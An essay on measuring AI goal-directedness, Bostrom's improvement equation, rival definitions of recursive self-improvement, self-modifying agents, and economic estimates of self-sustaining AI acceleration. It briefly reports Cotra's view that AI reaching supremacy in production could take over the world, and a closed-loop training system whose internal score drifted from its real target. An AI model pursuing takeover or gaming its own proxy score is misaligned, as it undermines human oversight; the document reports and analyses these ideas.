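The score depends on the goal we measure against. Suppose a courier can take routes of 3, 4 or 5 kilometres and always takes the 4-kilometre one. He scores zero for the goal of keeping the journey short, because assuming that he favours short routes, or long ones, predicts his choice no better than guessing. For the goal of passing a bakery on the 4-kilometre route, he scores 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options.

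If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for a set of possible goals and see which best predicts the behaviour. But if the set includes every imaginable goal, any agent that behaves consistently will look fully goal-directed, because one of the goals will be to do exactly what it does. So the choice of goals matters, for the same reason that Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal's description.

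To calculate MEG, we need to observe which options the system had, what it chose, and what each choice leads to. The score describes how well a goal predicts the choices we have already seen, but the goal may not predict new choices as well. If the cheese was always on the left, "find the cheese" and "turn left" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. We have to move the cheese to the right to find out which is correct.

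### Separating effort from ability in language models

A mouse that tries hard but can't smell cheese will get a low score for goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG mix up how hard a system tries with how capable it is. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities for a given goal, and calculate

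goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A less capable model can be more goal-directed than a more capable one, because goal-directedness here is the share of the improvement over random choice within a model's abilities that it actually achieves. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and that a model's abilities would let it average 18. If it averages 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A second model that measures blocks badly might be able to average only 16, but if it does average 16, its goal-directedness is 1.

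The hard part is finding out what a model could do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones and tested those separately. For example, to build the tallest tower, a model needs to estimate the blocks' heights. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. The researchers recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

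The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in worlds with three, four or five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor arrangement without taking any more. No model seemed fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, although for the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

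High ability didn't guarantee high goal-directedness. In another task, models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height. One action in five went wrong at random, and extracts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than the other models at the whole task, so they got lower goal-directedness scores.

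Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what it could have achieved.

The study offers some evidence that goal-directedness in one task predicts goal-directedness in another. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. But all of these tests used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues want hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields before anyone treats goal-directedness as a well-established property. The tests also measured only how far models pursued the goal in their instructions. A model that developers have trained to finish quickly may be serving that goal when it stops measuring the blocks.

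The method assumes that a model fully uses its abilities in the small tasks. If the model underuses them equally in the small tasks and the full task, the method will underestimate its abilities and the model will seem fully goal-directed.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal in new settings, by changing its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But its behaviour changed when the task became harder, which may reflect limited ability. Irrelevant objects that looked like goals could also affect it, which suggests that the agent was partly responding to appearances.

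The researchers also used probes, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Probes examine an observable feature of the system itself. Finding such information wouldn't prove that the agent acts on it, since a model may represent many facts it doesn't use, but it could help explain a failure. If the agent goes to the wrong place while its internal activity encodes the right one, we should look for the fault in its planning.

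Empowerment, a measure that dates from 2005, leaves goals out altogether. It is an agent's ability to influence what happens, expressed as the amount of information its actions can carry about the states that follow. An agent that can choose among four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, but it has none if all the doors open onto the same corridor. A choice between two outcomes counts as 1 bit however much better one is than the other. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) develops a way to estimate empowerment from text records of what agents did and observed. Estimating empowerment doesn't require guessing the agent's preferences, but it measures only how much the agent could change and can't predict which door it will choose.

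### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "optimisation power" for something different. His equation for how fast an AI improves is

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's equation, optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky's bits measure a result rather than effort, so we can't use them for optimisation power in this equation. If we did, a laboratory that got better results would by definition have put in more effort.

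*What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 LessWrong post, argues that Bostrom comes closest to defining the phrase in his equation, where the rate of improvement in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. The post calls this an "empty definition" because it relies on other vague words. Suppose an AI improves by 10 points in a month. One analyst could put the optimisation power at 20 and the recalcitrance at 2, and another could put them at 500 and 50. Both pairs would satisfy the equation, as would any other pair with the same ratio. If the AI improved by 20 points the next month, the analysts could attribute the faster improvement to more power or to less recalcitrance.

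The equation becomes useful once we measure effort separately, for example by counting hours of research. If 1,000 hours produced 10 points last year and 1,000 hours produced 5 points this year, recalcitrance has doubled from 100 to 200 hours per point. We can then predict next year's progress from the planned hours and test the prediction. But we also need a unit for intelligence, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom provides no units for any of the equation's three quantities.

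Benthall still thinks the equation helps us to reason about an AI that improves itself. He adapts a simple model in which optimisation power is αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders such as human researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

rate of improvement = (αI + β) / k,

and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence too, because a system may make the easy discoveries first and have to search longer for the rest:

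rate of improvement = (α₁I + β₁) / (α₂I + β₂).

As I becomes large, the rate settles at α₁/α₂. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each month, and there is no explosion. (Benthall writes that the rate always approaches this value from below, but if β₁/β₂ is greater than α₁/α₂, it starts higher and falls.)

To see how much depends on recalcitrance, suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 100 and a recalcitrance of 10, and that its optimisation power equals its intelligence, with no outside help.

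| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 1,102 | 12,151 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 484 | 1,156 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 340 | 580 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 241 | 326 |

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, progress does not accelerate. If it rises more slowly, as in the second row, growth is not exponential but still speeds up, with a gain of 384 points in the first two years and 672 in the next two.

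All of this depends on the scale. If we measure intelligence by the base-10 logarithm of these points, the system in the first row goes from 2 to 3.04 to 4.08, which is steady growth. As with Chalmers's comparison between humans and mice, we can't say whether intelligence is growing exponentially until we agree on a unit for it.

### Does improvement get harder?

Benthall tries to show that recalcitrance really would be high. He concentrates on prediction, since almost any goal requires it, and models a system that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them using data. It can improve in four ways:

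- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better beliefs. Benthall thinks it can't choose these intelligently, since by definition they are the beliefs it has before learning from data.
- It can get better data, but for this it has to interact with the outside world.

He concludes that a system can't achieve an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms. It would also need better hardware and data, which may become harder to obtain as the system grows. He therefore thinks regulators should worry less about algorithms and more about who controls data and computing hardware.

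Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* replied that Benthall had shown only that improvement must stop eventually, which is true of every real process. One observed that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both grow exponentially at first and then level off, but on very different scales. If improvement levels off far above human intelligence, the limit doesn't make us safer.

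Another reader doubted that prediction is only a matter of accurate updating. If it were, people would differ in intelligence only because of their speed and data. When memory and time are limited, prediction depends heavily on finding good approximations, and a system might improve these a great deal without new hardware. An AI with internet access would also have far more data than it could process, so it might be a long time before a shortage of data held it back.

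The same reader argued that to rule out an explosion, recalcitrance must rise at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little support for this. The table supports the first point, since progress keeps accelerating if recalcitrance rises more slowly than intelligence. Benthall's subtitle describes his paper as refuting Bostrom's argument, but he concedes that his case is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion. Neither he nor his critics had measurements of how much harder each improvement becomes as AI approaches and passes human ability.

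## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Bostrom's equation covers any improvement to an AI, whoever makes it. People use "recursive self-improvement" only when AI contributes to making better AI, but they disagree about how much the AI must contribute and what must result.

On 4 June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement had not begun, because no AI could yet design and develop its own successor without people. Four days later, in *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) presented evidence that a "prosaic" version had started at Anthropic.

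These answers are compatible. In Clark's prosaic version, AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. In his "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to design its successor without people, and he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Someone who reads only that recursive self-improvement has started can't tell which version is meant. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to something weaker than either, AI that helps speed up AI research.

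### Four conditions

Cunningham lists his definitions by date, but we can also sort them by what they require. Some come from a 2019 paper on growth by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and from two 2025 essays on AI research, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Condition | Definitions that require it |
|---|---|
| Feedback: AI helps to make better AI | Axios; Davidson and three co-authors (2026) |
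| Full automation: AI makes better AI without people | Favaro and Clark; Clark's "maximalist" version; Eth and Davidson's "ASARA" |
| Acceleration: progress keeps getting faster | Clark's "prosaic" version; Ho and Whitfill's "software intelligence explosion" |
| Infinity: growth passes every limit by some date | The "Type II" explosion of Aghion, Jones and Jones; the "mathematical singularity" of Davidson and three co-authors |

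Eth and Davidson separate two of these conditions, automated AI research and runaway progress. They use "ASARA" (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) to mean AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They treat the claim that ASARA would trigger runaway progress as a hypothesis, so someone can accept that ASARA is coming and still doubt that runaway progress will follow.

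AI can help make better AI without progress accelerating. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year, and a new coding assistant cuts the time needed for each point by a third. The models now gain 15 points a year. If later assistants save no more time than this one, the rate will stay at 15.

Clark's main evidence for the prosaic version is an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The rise became steeper in 2026, as we would expect if the gains were compounding, but showing that they were would require evidence that each gain helped produce the next. Clark doesn't claim that his evidence is conclusive.

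Progress can also accelerate with no help from AI, for example when a laboratory triples its staff and its stock of chips every year. And it can accelerate while people still do part of the work. If AI takes over half of the steps in a project, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths, and does them almost instantly, the project runs two, then four, then eight times as fast.

Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Favaro and Clark expect that once AI does all the research, the pace will depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the AI finds more efficient methods. If an experiment needs all of a company's chips for a month, replacing the staff with AI won't make it finish sooner.

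Acceleration also does not have to lead to infinity. In what Aghion and his co-authors call a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. These periods add up to 24 months, so ability would pass every finite level within two years. If the doublings instead take 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 (12 divided by the number of the doubling), each is still faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. Ability would double 82 times in the first five years and still be finite.

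Both series begin with 12 and 6, so nobody could tell them apart for the first 18 months. Nobody could ever tell from a record that growth would reach infinity, because every record is finite. This condition is therefore best understood as a property of an equation. Genewein and colleagues note that in natural systems friction usually slows such growth long before it reaches infinity, which produces an S-shaped curve. David Roodman's 2020 equation for world output goes to infinity in finite time, but he wrote that the real economy wouldn't.

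The other three are easier to observe. A company can check its records to see how much of its code AI wrote, and it can give AI a project to see whether it can complete it without help. Acceleration takes longer to establish, because we need at least three measurements to compare two rates of progress, and many more if the measurements are noisy. We also need to agree on a unit of ability, as we do for Bostrom's equation.

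### From better machines to an explosion

I. J. Good thought that feedback would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but his definition allows the gains to shrink. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100, its successor has 110, and each further gain is half the previous one. The next machines have 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none reaches 120.

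Progress also slows down if the gains stay equal but each takes twice as long as the last. Good's argument was about designing machines, but they also have to be built. Even if a machine can design its successor in an afternoon, the factory needed to build it may not be ready for two years.

Good's argument doesn't require any machine to alter itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which an AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals. The easy form would be enough for the intelligence explosion Good described, if the gains were large and quick enough.

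Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, so a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers should be able to design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If the designers' intelligence is set at 100, the first three machines are at 110, 121 and about 133, and the twenty-fifth passes 1,000.

The thesis is hard to test because "10 per cent more intelligent" needs a scale, as Chalmers's comparison with a mouse did. Researchers could test a narrower version by giving several AI models the same computing budget, asking each to train a small model, and checking whether the models with higher scores on ordinary tests produced better small models. This would at least show whether design ability rises with general ability, and how steeply.

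*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that philosophers have not given enough support for the growth this hypothesis assumes. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, returns on drug and agricultural research have fallen rapidly, and the same will probably happen in AI research. Even a small decline matters because it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

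To see how much it matters, suppose each gain is 95 per cent of the one before, so that they run 10 per cent, 9.5, 9.0 and so on.

| Rounds of improvement | Ability if every gain is 10% | Ability if gains shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 161 | 154 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 695 |

With shrinking gains, ability never gets much above 700, however many rounds there are. If 100 is human level, a machine at 700 would be very capable, but not orders of magnitude above humans.

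One reply is that better AI also increases the research effort. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but the laboratory has three times as many AI researchers, that improvement will still take less time than the last one. As with recalcitrance, the pace depends on whether research gets harder faster than the research force grows. Economists express this comparison as an elasticity.

Thorstad also regards prolonged exponential or hyperbolic growth as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. But prolonged exponential growth has happened at least once in computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 50 per cent a year for six decades, a roughly 37-billion-fold increase. This example only partly answers Thorstad, since the chip industry had to keep expanding its research to sustain the growth, and the growth was not hyperbolic.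 Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, but add that nobody knows when friction would begin to slow AI research.

Favaro and Clark answer doubts about continued progress by pointing out that every ability they can measure has followed the same curve, which has not yet started to flatten. This is weak evidence about the long run because the two paths in the table differ by only 7 points after five rounds, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

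I think Thorstad's objection shows that Good was wrong to say an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But it doesn't justify near-certainty that there will be no explosion, because the result depends on a rate of decline that nobody has measured for AI doing its own research.

### Milestones on the way to full automation

People set the threshold for "full automation" in different places. Ajeya Cotra warns in her post for Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a forecaster's median if they expect it within a few years. She had previously defined AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. A company could therefore qualify while its staff still contributed 20 per cent of its progress, whereas Favaro and Clark's definition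 would require it to do without them entirely.

Cotra divides the same range into adequacy, parity and supremacy. Adequacy is the point at which machines alone can just about keep a sector going. Parity is the point at which a company would lose more by removing its AI than by removing its people, and she places her old definition a little beyond it. The two losses needn't add up to 100 per cent. If we took away all farm machinery, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but without people they would fall by 100 per cent, because the machinery can't run a farm by itself. Farming therefore hasn't reached adequacy.

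Adequacy is the milestone we are most likely to overlook. When AI can only just do research alone, no company has a reason to let it work that way, because research with people is so much faster. In spring 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If all the people stopped working, she expected teams of AI agents to get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they could already make slow progress. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

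Cotra also applies the three milestones to AI *production*, which includes chip factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. AI could reach supremacy in research and still depend on people for electricity. The distinction matters because her claim that AI could trivially take over the world is about supremacy in production, by which time she expects automated armies.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes progress as a series of increasingly capable AI systems. The superhuman coder is followed by the superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The superintelligent AI researcher comes next and is "vastly better" than the best human researchers. The last is artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

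Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to make "vastly better" precise. They require the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher to be twice as large as the step from an automated version of a leading company's median researcher to the superhuman one. But the requirement depends on how we measure the steps. Suppose the median researcher produces 10 useful results a year and the best produces 30. If we measure by subtraction, the first step is 20, so the second must be 40, and a superintelligent researcher must produce 70. If we measure by ratio, the first step triples output, so the second must triple it twice, and a superintelligent researcher must produce 270.

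Later definitions rely on the number of AI copies and their speed. Davidson and Tom Houlden define ASARA as AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. For a company with 100 researchers, this equals 90,000 people, at least for thinking work. Anyone can check the number of copies and their speed, but "equally capable" still needs a test. The definition also depends on how many chips the company has, so a company could meet it by opening a data centre without changing its model.

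The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, by estimating the 80 per cent time horizon that such a coder would need and extrapolating METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. In 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The time horizon is observable, but forecasters have to judge how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

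### Who checks the improvement?

None of these milestones specifies who decides whether a new system is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes that question central to its survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, which it sorts by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Correcting a draft, or saving a useful procedure for later | 393 |
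| Itself, through training | Learning from solutions that it wrote | 340 |
| The evaluator | Building a better judge of answers | 318 |
| AI research | Proposing and running experiments | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

They also sort the work by how much human review it involves. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", changes are accepted if they pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

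Chen and colleagues call recursive self-improvement "open-ended" only if the system changes itself and also changes either the standard for improvement or the process that produces it, with no fixed external measure of its progress. This condition is different from full automation. A company that let AI do all its research but kept a fixed set of human-chosen tests would meet Favaro and Clark's definition, but its AI would not count as open-ended under Chen and colleagues' definition.

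Nearly all the surveyed papers study "bounded self-refinement", or improvement against a fixed outside standard. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that over two-thirds of surveyed self-improvement systems rely on a target that a machine can check, and argues that a fixed check limits how far a system can improve. For example, a program that learns from 500 tests has nothing more to learn from them once it passes them all, and by then it may have learned mistakes that the tests don't catch.

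A 2024 study by Jie Huang and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that language models mostly couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

The most closed loop in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, which handled all the post-training (the further training that adapts a model after its main training) of a 30-billion-parameter model. For several weeks, it proposed changes, launched training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no person involved. Its model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

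Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on the outside target stayed the same. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a change. It had therefore revised how it searched for improvements, but people had still set the objective and the range of changes it could try. In Cotra's terms, it was at least adequate at one part of AI development.

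Chen and colleagues call the collection in their survey a sample, and one person did the classification and corrections. Nearly all the published work is bounded, but the leading companies don't publish everything they do, so we can't tell from the survey how closed the loops inside those companies are.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

Programs that edit themselves seem to fit the term "self-improvement" best. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) shows that whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

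The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and four colleagues presented in 2025, tests changes to itself instead of proving that they help. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and a "harness", the surrounding code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent rewrites its harness, and coding benchmarks show whether the new version works better. The system keeps an archive of its modifications, so it can build on more than one line of development.

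The agent doesn't retrain its language model, and it depends on fixed benchmarks and standards of success that people chose. As Chen and colleagues report, Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar object that current self-improving agents follow a hard-coded improvement procedure and vary only what they apply it to.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has feedback but not full automation. Editing its harness is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing itself. However, Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested written procedures, another part of the harness. Procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

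Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which Zhang and colleagues adopt, separates self-modification from weak and strong recursive self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites itself to avoid detection modifies itself but does not necessarily get better. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In the strong form, it gets better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current systems in the weak category and think no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

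Experts disagree about how close recursive self-improvement is. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Der Spiegel (2026) that self-improving AI is where image generation was ten years ago, shortly before the pictures became startlingly realistic. He thinks all the remaining obstacles have solutions that only need refinement. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford, said in June that algorithmic self-improvement still depended on humans, partly because of how AI gets its goals.

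An agent's own test score doesn't show whether it has become better at improving. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another self-modifying system, judges an agent by the results of its descendants. It uses "clade metaproductivity" to estimate how well the agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, will do.

| | Own score | Descendants' scores | Descendants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
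| Agent A | 40 | 41, 42, 40, 39, 41 | 40.6 |
| Agent B | 35 | 38, 44, 50, 47, 52 | 46.2 |

We will develop A further if we choose by the agents' own scores, but B if we choose by their descendants' scores. B does worse on the tests but seems to be a better starting point.

This average can be an observable feature or a forecast, depending on how we use it. Dairy farmers rate a bull by his daughters' milk, since he gives none himself. The yields of 50 daughters are a record, but a farmer who pays for the bull is predicting what his next daughters will produce. Similarly, the average of 46.2 is a record of five agents that already exist, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses its estimates to guide its search, which makes them forecasts about agents that don't exist yet.

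A new agent has no descendants and so no such record. We would have to guess its number from its relatives or its code, which would make the number entirely a forecast. A short record can also be misleading, because one lucky edit early in B's line could have raised the scores of every later agent that inherited it.

The record also depends on the conditions under which the agent's descendants are tested. B's descendants might do much worse with a different language model inside them, or if the tests involved chemistry instead of programming, just as a bull's daughters might do worse on poorer pasture.

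We could test how well a score based on an agent's first ten descendants predicts the performance of later ones by ranking 50 agents on that score, producing ten more descendants from each, and comparing the rankings. If the agents whose early descendants did best also had the best later ones, we could place some trust in the score for agents and tests of that kind. If an agent's own test score predicted the later descendants' performance just as well, we wouldn't need to wait for the first ten.

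## Measuring whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration

We can judge an AI laboratory by whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, much as we can judge a self-modifying agent by its descendants. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out when this would happen and estimates how close we are. Because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to full automation, the paper defines a narrower term, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

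Those inputs have been growing. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This growth can speed up progress without any help from AI, so faster improvement in AI's measured abilities isn't enough to show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

### Why the threshold is 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If increasing the number of researchers by 1 per cent increases discoveries by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. For larger changes, a constant elasticity works as an exponent, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

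Cunningham and colleagues apply Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, which is 10 per cent growth. Later it stands at 200, and the same number of researchers add 15 a year, so growth has fallen to 7.5 per cent. They would have to add 20 to keep growth at 10 per cent, and more than 20 to speed it up. With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth accelerates only if the yearly addition rises by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. The ratio of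 these two percentage rises is called the elasticity, so it must be above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

AI that does research adds another route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements to the algorithms. The total elasticity is now

direct effect of past discoveries + (response of capability to efficiency × response of discovery to capability).

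We multiply the effects along the route because each step scales the one before. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent, the route contributes 0.8. With a direct effect of 0.4, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. Without AI's help, the total would be 0.4.

The table compares three values of the total elasticity, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With a constant elasticity E, each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before.

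| Total elasticity | Months for each of the first five doublings | Months for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 41.8 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 3.4 |

Below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates. Even in the top row, half of the 0.8 could come from the route through AI.

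### The calibration

Nobody has measured all of these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three terms that laboratories could measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power used for experiments.

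The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. This method works if efficiency has grown at a steady rate, because the extra effort must then have just offset the increasing difficulty of research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how capability responds to efficiency using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms help as much as the extra compute they replace, so doubling efficiency should add 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

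With a return of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 ECI points. To sustain the process, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so the threshold is an increase in research effort of about 17 per cent per point (1.17 to the power of 4.5 is about 2). Cunningham and colleagues give 15 per cent because they read 1/6.5, or 0.15, directly as a percentage.

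They estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is roughly 9 per cent per point compounded over 16 points. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48 per cent, and the three terms multiply to 0.56. The engineers would have needed an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

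Unlike Bostrom's equation and Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, the calculation doesn't need an agreed unit of intelligence. If Epoch AI stretched its scale so that every gap was twice as wide, doubling efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would contribute half as much to research, so the product would still be 0.56.

### How reliable is the estimate?

In a note for METR, two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and only a first draft. The weakest part is how research effort responds to capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

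Even if engineers worked four times as fast, research as a whole would speed up by less, because faster engineers don't create more chips. One study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If we take a third as labour's share of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. That is only 3 per cent per ECI point, which lowers the product from 0.56 to 0.19.

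An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 10 per cent in total, and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by about 17.5 per cent, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

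The return of 1 is uncertain because it relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, and other estimates range widely. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year and the estimate of 9 per cent per ECI point.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
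|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 20% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 | 17% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all of training, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 8% | 1.18 |

If the tenfold estimate is right and the engineers' report is accurate, AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. The opposite conclusion therefore depends heavily on which efficiency estimate we choose.

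In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate how fast OpenAI's staff and computing power grew after 2022, give computing power two-thirds of the weight, and get a return of about 0.96. This supports the figure for research effort, but it doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table because they also assume that efficiency roughly triples each year. They warn that counting only a laboratory's own inputs leaves out ideas from universities. University research probably grows more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return.

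More recent data could lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If this made research effort grow much faster while efficiency kept growing at the old rate, each unit of effort would be achieving less. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this growth because they think AI still accounts for a small part of research spending.

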